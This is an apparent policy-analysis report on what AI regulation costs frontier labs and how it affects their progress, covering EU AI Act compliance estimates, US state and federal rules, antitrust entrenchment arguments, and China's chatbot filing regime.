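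His earlier *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* describes a proposal by President Biden's Commerce Department for quarterly reports on frontier models. The department estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Business groups called this far too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official paperwork estimates have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Among 200 that Congress's auditors checked in 2018, one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

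The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank, which wanted stricter rules, published it while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version under negotiation, by adding up the costs of in-house tests, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The euro costs below are based on its figures for each part.

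| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a lab can reuse. If the same chips trained four models, the share at 10²⁶ FLOP would be nearly 0.3%. On the other hand, the final Act is milder than the draft.

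Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office estimated compliance costs of about $600,000 up front and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. These figures are for AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring, and are of little use for estimating the cost of developing a frontier model.

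### A frontier lab and a small company

A deliberately high estimate of compliance costs for a leading lab is about $12 million. It assumes five major models a year at €1.4 million each for the EU, 2,810 hours of work for each of the three state laws at $395 an hour, and €0.4 million for the yearly outside audit that Illinois will require. The hours are Rinehart's highest figure, and the rate is the market rate he gives for a contract software engineer. The audit cost is The Future Society's price for its most expensive evaluation.

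OpenAI probably spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, so compliance costs of $12 million would be 0.13% of that budget. If every leading lab cut research by the same share, the parameters from the French patent study would imply a loss of about 0.01 ECI points a year, or six to nine hours of progress. Compliance would have to cost at least ten times more to slow the frontier by 1%, and a slowdown that small would be undetectable even with three years of data.

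Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) provides a rough yardstick for a start-up. It describes a hypothetical company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million to spend on AI research and development. Compliance in The Future Society's cheapest case would take about a quarter of that research budget. But the AI model in that case costs €61 million to build, 18 times the budget, and a small company that could not afford to build such a model would not face the compliance costs.

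A small company might well build a hiring tool on another company's model. The compliance cost that Germany estimates for a high-risk system would then take up about a sixth of the small company's research budget in the first year. Small companies also have trouble working out which rules apply to them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on interviews with companies, found that the main obstacle was the overlap between the AI Act and other EU rules, such as those on medical devices and machinery. This burden may hold back European products, but these companies are not advancing the frontier.

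### Scarce staff

Salaries can understate what a lab gives up when researchers move to compliance work. The Future Society assumed that testing a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy five people for more than five months. Two of them would be specialists in attacking models, at up to €425,000 a year each. If 1,000 researchers share $9 billion of computing, each decides how to use about $9 million of it, roughly 20 times that salary. The lab could therefore lose far more than a researcher's salary, unless colleagues can use the computing just as well.

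Across five models a year, the specialists' work adds up to 53 person-months, or four to five people working full-time. That is under half a percent of a staff of 1,000 researchers. If only 20 people at the lab can do the work, it takes up 22% of their time and will delay other projects that depend on them.

When a lab moves staff to compliance work, the effect on progress depends on what they were doing before. If they were testing finished models, releases slip while internal research continues. If they were engineers on training runs, the next model comes late. Anthropic moved people from other teams to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so such diversion does happen, though probably not only because of the law. A lab can also hire and train more specialists, which would make the loss more like a one-off delay than a lasting slowdown.

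Engineers who understand a fault have to help with the incident report, often while they are still fixing it. New York will allow 72 hours to file a report, compared with 15 days in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the report needs only the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so the work amounts to hours unless incidents become frequent.

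Outside evaluators may be harder to find than staff. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's Code excuses developers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, so a shortage need not stop a release. The Illinois audit is annual and checks compliance with the law, and a lab can release models while the auditor works.

### The entrenchment argument

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has become the most prominent critic of the labs' motives. In a 2025 speech, he said he feared that a hasty regulatory response would "squelch innovation" and further entrench the largest technology companies (FTC, 2025). In September 2026, he criticized AI companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said in Washington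 (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for such an exemption. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Ferguson has also warned of a "moat" around the leading companies.

The argument that leading labs use regulation to entrench themselves holds only if compliance costs are largely fixed, so that they weigh more on a small lab. Small rivals must also bear those costs, the leaders must lobby for the rules, and some rivals must give up as a result. The lobbying matters more to the accusation of bad faith than to the effect on competition, since a sincere campaign for safety could entrench a company just as well.

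The Future Society's figures support the point about fixed costs. Between its smallest and largest cases, compute rises 100-fold and investment 33-fold, but compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold. This is partly because the memo assumes the same €360,000 for documentation and quality management at every size. Still, a safety framework for a small model needs many of the same pages as one for a large model. Under California's ballot proposal, by contrast, companies with less revenue would pay smaller assessments.

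American laws largely spare the leading labs' small rivals. The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a draft federal bill uses the same threshold, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, but these duties start only at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. A training run of that size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, and in 2025 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done one. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million, however, so a small lab that belongs to a large company is not exempt from the heavier duties.

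Europe gives small labs less protection because its threshold for systemic risk depends on compute rather than revenue. Mistral, whose largest models are probably above that threshold, has many of the same duties as OpenAI. The European Commission says only "a handful of companies" develop such models, and estimates that training one at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A lab with that much money would seldom decide against training a model because of about €1 million in compliance costs.

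### What the labs lobby for

The leading labs have supported some AI regulation and resisted some. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed bills in California in 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing of frontier models. But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws. The California Legislature lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, among the opponents of SB 53.

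Large labs have reason to support the newer state laws even if the laws harm no competitor, because the laws resemble the labs' existing practices and are nearly uniform across states. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a lab meets SB 53's duty to publish a report on each model if it already publishes the required information in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The three states also use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, so labs don't face a different set of rules in each one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a national standard in practice.

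Amodei defends tougher rules on safety grounds. He compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that his essay would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. But the rules would also hurt Anthropic, because the leading labs' models would be tested first. In June, Anthropic kept Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days on the government's orders. Testing could still favour the leading labs if they had more staff to get their models through it quickly.

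The labs disagree about the antitrust exemption. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that the companies were already discussing safety and needed no waiver. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, described the plan as another attempt by incumbents to shape the rules. Gomez and Amodei are competitors, and both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

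Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, has also fought large technology companies but reaches the opposite conclusion about regulation. She considers self-regulation a failure and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Developers of open-weight models object more to the type of duty than to its cost. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, called the 2025 version of the RAISE Act unworkable for covered open-source developers. It also warned that companies' research labs might leave New York or end collaborations with universities there. A rule requiring control over every downloaded copy, like the shutdown duty in early versions of SB 1047, would burden an open developer far more than a closed one, regardless of wealth. New York has since amended the act, and according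 to Morrison Foerster, it now mainly requires developers to publish documents, file reports and pay fees. These duties are much easier for an open developer to meet than control over downloaded copies.

### When a leader gains from a costly rule

Economists have a name for the strategy Ferguson suspects. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from "raising rivals' costs", even if its own costs also rise. A simple model shows the condition. Two labs sell the same service, each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls by a dollar for every extra unit on the market. The leader then sells

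q = (A − 2c₁ + c₂) ÷ 3

where A is the price at which nobody would buy, c₁ is the leader's cost per unit and c₂ is the rival's. If a law adds a dollar to both costs, the leader sells a third of a unit less and loses profit. If it adds one dollar to the leader's cost and three to the rival's, the leader sells a third of a unit more. The leader gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

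Safety frameworks and model reports don't fit the formula well, because they cost the same however many customers the lab serves. A fixed cost helps the leader only if it keeps a rival out of the market. A compliance bill of €1.4 million would deter a lab only if the lab expected less than €1.4 million in profit from a model that costs about €2 billion to build, and few investors would start such a project for so small a return.

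Other policies may help the leading labs by affecting their customers. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) analysed a market with one model provider and two competing companies that adapt its model. Policies that promoted competition on quality raised the provider's profit and lowered that of the two companies. The paper did not study safety rules, so its result only suggests that a policy may help a company other than the one it targets.

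Rivals have not dropped out so far. In August 2026, Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in the supply of chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This is weak evidence about the future, because most of the state duties are too recent to have driven anyone out. If the number of competitors does fall, the cause will be hard to identify. *US enforcers 'vigilant' for anticompetitive 'clouds' in AI future, FTC's Holyoak says* (Swift, 2025) reports that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, warned that high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects might eventually consolidate the industry. In The Future Society's largest case, building the model costs about 1,400 times as much as complying with the rules.

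### Fewer rivals and the pace of the frontier

If a much heavier law drove some labs out, the frontier might move more slowly or more quickly. Economists have debated for decades how competition affects innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought large companies with market power could best afford research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, because the new product partly replaces profits it already earns. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues found support for both views in data on British companies, where innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that companies with similar technology innovate to escape each other, while companies far behind give up when competition leaves them too little to gain from catching up.

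The leading AI labs are close together, often a point or two apart on the ECI, so on this theory losing a strong rival would give the others less reason to hurry. GPT-4's year-long lead may have had a similar effect, since frontier progress sped up soon after it ended. But better training methods arrived in the same period and could explain the faster pace on their own.

By contrast, concentrating resources in fewer labs can speed up frontier progress. If one of five equal labs closed and its chips and researchers were split evenly among the other four, each would have 25% more resources. With the French parameters, each would progress 12% to 19% faster, and the frontier would rise by about 16 points a year instead of 14. If weaker competition led the remaining labs to cut research spending by a fifth, the gain would vanish (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Any discoveries the fifth lab might have made on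 its own would also be lost.

The antitrust exemption that Amodei proposed would affect frontier progress more directly than any compliance paperwork. It would let labs agree to slow down without any of them leaving the market. If the agreement left out smaller labs, they could use the time to catch up, which would reduce the leaders' advantage. If it bound every lab, frontier progress would slow and the leaders would keep their lead.

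## China's generative AI rules and the pace of its labs

Since August 2023, China has required a government check before a chatbot opens to the public, whereas American and European law mostly lets developers launch a model first and answer to regulators afterwards. China also has several labs close enough to the frontier that a slowdown there would matter.

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

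The legal basis for the check is the interim measures for generative AI services. The final version of July 2023 exempted research and softened some of the draft's other demands. The April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which is impossible for anyone training on web text. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy instead. The draft also referred to an older type of security assessment that involved the police, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. In the end, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) alone took charge of enforcement.

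Article 17 covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot or image generator. The company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality left over from rules on recommendation algorithms. The second filing is much harder. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, a list of blocked keywords, its data-labelling rules and a set of test questions, and gives officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe this "dual filing".

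The thresholds models must meet come from a technical standard which, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), lists categories of risk, the minimum amount of adversarial testing and the acceptable level of risk. In the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The standard also affects training itself, because the company must drop a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. It has since become a national standard, GB/T 45654–2025.

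Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the officials mainly test for forbidden content. Zou and Zhang, legal and media scholars, describe the measures as aimed particularly at content safety and security. Dangerous skills get much less attention. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) saw no sign that the government checks new models for hacking or biological capabilities.

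Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that lawyers saw many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, so registration worked like licensing. Bit Wise's account of repeated testing supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots.

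China has no general AI law to replace this system, though one has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The government has instead added rules for particular products. The latest, from July 2026, cover human-like services such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These rules could cost a lab some revenue from companion apps, but they add little work to building the underlying model.

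### How many services have passed, and how fast

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on an already filed model had completed a separate local registration. The table's earlier totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

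| End of | Services filed in total | New filings per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

The CAC now clears about two and a half times as many services a month as in 2024. This makes a growing backlog less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The totals are also a poor measure of frontier work. Most of these services are far from the frontier, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the totals don't count models or companies.

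No official figures show how long a filing takes. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust the model and try again, but that some might have to repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which only about 45% had filed. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutes, which may never have wanted to launch them. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the volume, and in August 2024 its head promised to reduce companies' compliance costs. Abiri gives the best available estimate for the leading labs, which is that most of their models began passing within weeks.

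Companies have reason to take the filing seriously. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign with failure to file among its first targets. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, but that total covers many kinds of violation.

### The launches that review delayed

Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which waited about six months for its assessment, remains the clearest documented delay. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, sixteen days after the measures took effect. For most of that time, Baidu was waiting for the government to finish writing the rules. It released a stronger model, ERNIE 3.5, in June, before the public launch, and announced ERNIE 4.0 in October. The wait delayed public access, but there is no sign that it held up the next model.

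No similar case has since come to light among the leading labs. DeepSeek's chatbot was among the 346 services that had filed by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). ChinaTalk's contributor wrote that Kimi K3, from Moonshot, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), appeared "seemingly without close scrutiny".

Delays in China are probably under-reported, because a Chinese company that needs the CAC's goodwill has good reason not to blame the regulator, whereas an American company that launches late in Europe can gain by doing so. A better test would compare when the same model opened to users in China and abroad, since Bit Wise suggests that some companies launch overseas first while they wait for their filing. No such comparison seems to have been published.

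### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models in 2026 lag the frontier by four months. Kimi K3 fits that estimate, since its gap to Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals about four and a half months of normal progress. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that two Chinese models are four to seven months behind, but this covers only hacking tasks.

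Estimates of the lag based on public models depend on release dates, so a late release can look like slow development. If review held every Chinese model back by six weeks, a four-month lag would reflect only about two and a half months of difference in capability. American labs also have unreleased models that are ahead of their public ones. The gap between the best models inside each country's labs could therefore be longer or shorter than four months.

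The American lead over Chinese models on the public ranking that Abiri cites shrank sharply between early 2024 and early 2025, while the rules were in force. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, at steady six-month intervals. If the filing system took much development time from every generation, Chinese labs would probably have fallen further behind. But other things also changed during this period, and some mattered far more than the filing.

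### Chips and distillation

The United States has required export licences for shipments of Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, so Chinese labs have been under chip controls the whole time the generative AI rules have been in force. ChatGPT came out nine months before the rules took effect, which leaves almost no earlier record for comparison. A difference-in-differences study of Chinese and American labs would attribute the effects of both policies to whichever one the researcher was studying.

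Chinese labs are severely short of computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's estimates, the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. This shortage could easily explain a four-month lag even if the CAC's rules had no effect.

Other factors have helped Chinese labs keep up. They can learn from published American research, and American labs accuse them of distilling American models without permission. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Chinese AI companies also raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in all of 2025, and China's AI computing capacity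 grew 177% in a year, according to a government-affiliated report summarized in UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). However, ChinaTalk warns that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much computing capacity China has.

Because some of these influences shorten the lag and others lengthen it, a short lag does not prove that the Chinese rules did not slow the labs. Without the rules, the lag might have been three months instead of four, and the public data would look much the same.

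The delays of late 2026 are better documented. So far they come partly from American companies' own safeguards, but US policy could prolong them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed insiders, says Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. According to the report, a US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, could push the launch into 2027. It also says that Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, would expect the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that capacity.

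If each Moonshot generation still brought the same gain, a twelve-month interval would halve the company's pace. A lab that had kept up with the frontier's 14 points a year would gain only 7 and fall another six months behind every year. No estimate of how much filing slows a lab comes close to that. None of the insiders blamed Chinese review for the delays, though they might have been reluctant to.

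Researchers could partly separate the effect of the rules from that of chip export controls by comparing companies inside China, which all face the same controls. One comparison would be between companies that offer public chatbots and those that sell only to businesses and so have an easier filing. But Bit Wise heard that regulators sometimes apply the harder filing to business products too, so the two groups would overlap. The companies also differ in how many chips they have.

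### Content, launch dates and capability

The argument that the rules slowed Chinese labs relies on Baidu's wait, the staff time spent on forbidden content, and the limits on training data. The data limits are the most plausible way for the rules to reduce capability, because a lab that must drop a website for its politics also loses any useful text on it. How often this happens is not public, and neither the labs nor outside researchers have shown that it delayed a training run.

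The rules delayed public access to chatbots, by months for Baidu's customers, and they constrain how every public chatbot in China answers political questions. The evidence suggests they had little effect on the skills that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures, since a model that refuses to discuss a banned subject can still solve a mathematics problem. They may have slowed capability progress slightly, but the chip shortage makes any such effect impossible to measure with public data.

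### Whether the leniency is deliberate

Zhang argues that Chinese AI law is lenient by design. In her view, the measures offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and local governments that Beijing wants the industry to grow. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk of accidents that stricter rules could have prevented. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes an attempt to balance censorship with leadership in AI, and treats the narrower scope of the final measures as their most significant change.

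If the leniency is deliberate, the labs' progress can affect regulation as well as the reverse. Chinese regulators softened the draft in 2023, when their labs were well behind ChatGPT. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's R1 model put Chinese labs at the global frontier in early 2025 and gave Chinese leaders new confidence. In 2026, with the labs closer still, the government began to consider tighter controls. A researcher who saw strict rules alongside strong labs might conclude that the rules did no harm, even if regulators had adopted them because the labs were already strong.

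Observers differ on how much power the government has to stop a dangerous model. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, wrote in July that no existing mechanism gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or decide who could use it. Compliance Week, a trade publication, describes the filing system as such a control, which Beijing could extend. Both can be right. Officials can use the filing to keep a chatbot from the Chinese public because of its answers, but it was not designed to stop a lab from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

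On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published a draft rule that would fill part of that gap. It would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold. Until the rule is final, companies must register their exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners can still use covered models through apps and APIs without a licence.

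China's draft rule would restrict AI exports, not training, and offers streamlined licences for open-source technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* overstates its effect when it predicts that the restrictions will hamper development because Chinese labs are training ever larger models. Labs could lose foreign revenue, and if they published fewer weights they would learn less from one another. In the short run the draft might even speed up releases, since ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

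China could still impose stricter control over releases. In July, three of ChinaTalk's four contributors gave a 45% to 65% chance that China would give ministries and trusted companies access to its first model as capable as Claude Mythos before releasing it more widely. The fourth thought the state was more likely to keep such a model secret. Either choice could keep the model from the Chinese public for months or longer, while the lab that built it kept using it to develop its next model.

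## Changes of administration and policy in the United States

American federal policy on frontier developers has changed direction twice since August 2023, while Chinese labs have worked under one filing system. President Biden ordered developers to report to the government. President Trump cancelled that order on the day he returned to office, and in June 2026 his administration began asking developers to let it test new models. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, so policy may shift again.

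### What the federal government has asked of developers

| Date | Federal action | Duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of safety tests |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (Trump) | None; it ended the reports |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None; it targets state AI laws |
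| 20 March 2026 | Legislative framework | None; it asks Congress for one national standard |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | None compulsory; developers may let the government test models before release |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | None legally binding; companies promise to police themselves |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | None so far |

Only Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), created a standing duty for frontier developers. The export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market was also binding, but it applied to one company for eighteen days.

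Biden's order did not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Even by one technology executive's high estimate, the quarterly reports proposed under it would have cost a company less than 0.01% of what OpenAI probably spent on research computing in 2025. In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump nonetheless described Biden's order as an attempt "to paralyze this industry."

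Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In July 2025 the White House followed with an action plan against "red tape and onerous regulation", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. By then few federal rules for frontier developers remained.

CIO Dive calls the June 2026 order a "striking about-face" and says the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model made officials reconsider. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The main difference for developers is that taking part is voluntary.

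The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The Associated Press reported that its promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Large developers already have similar duties in California or will have them in Illinois, so a company that keeps every promise may change little.

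The Super Intelligence Force is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter also includes finding ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", so it could recommend action that needs no new law. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which makes a recommendation to slow the labs unlikely.

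### The fight over state laws

After January 2025, the binding American rules on frontier models came from the states, and the administration tried to block those rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a preemption measure, voting 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The December order therefore relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws that conflict with national policy. States with such laws would lose part of a federal broadband grant, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The March 2026 framework then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome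 national standard".

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each federal step. In July 2026, for example, the FTC proposed a statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override conflicting state laws, even if Congress had never said so. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

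Pressure from Washington may have helped defeat a state AI bill without a court ruling. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a state Senate nomination with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

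The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but legislators could have had other reasons. The change should have almost no effect on frontier progress, because the Colorado law concerns automated decisions about people, not the training of frontier models.

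The FRONTIER Act could matter more, because it would impose the first federal statutory duties on frontier developers. It grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have preempted state rules for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the preemption, and Fiefia later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

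The bill that the two representatives introduced on 23 July would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also California's threshold. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their generally applicable laws.

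Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a floor, so that stronger state laws survive. For example, a federal floor that gave developers 15 days to report an incident would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place and override only longer state deadlines, such as 30 days. If the same rule were a ceiling, it would override New York's deadline. Even with a floor, someone would have to decide which law is stronger when state and federal laws are designed differently.

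*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. As of late November, Trahan had published only a summary of the new text.

At a panel on 1 December, the speakers disagreed less than the bills suggest. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to Congress and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. Butler would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wanted one standard for the 50 states and warned that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

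The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and faster adoption by ordinary businesses does not necessarily mean faster progress at the frontier.

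Replacing state frontier laws with one federal law seems to save a frontier lab very little on paperwork. At the highest estimate of working time, each state law costs a lab about $1.1 million in its first year, so replacing three of them with one federal law would save about $2.2 million, or 0.02% of OpenAI's research computing budget. If all 50 states passed such a law and a lab could reuse none of its paperwork, it would spend about $55 million. With the parameters from the French patent study, that cost would slow the frontier by about 0.05 ECI points a year if every leading lab faced it.

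Federal preemption could have a larger effect on capability if it blocked a strict law that a state would otherwise pass, such as a new version of California's SB 1047. That benefit to the labs is speculative, and a federal minimum standard would not provide it because states could still pass stricter laws.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they held at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their AI proposals range from testing standards to a halt in development. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before release. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a "pause on advanced AI development", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

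Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. To override a veto, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026), including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings first and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It also calls congressional preemption "far less likely" than before.

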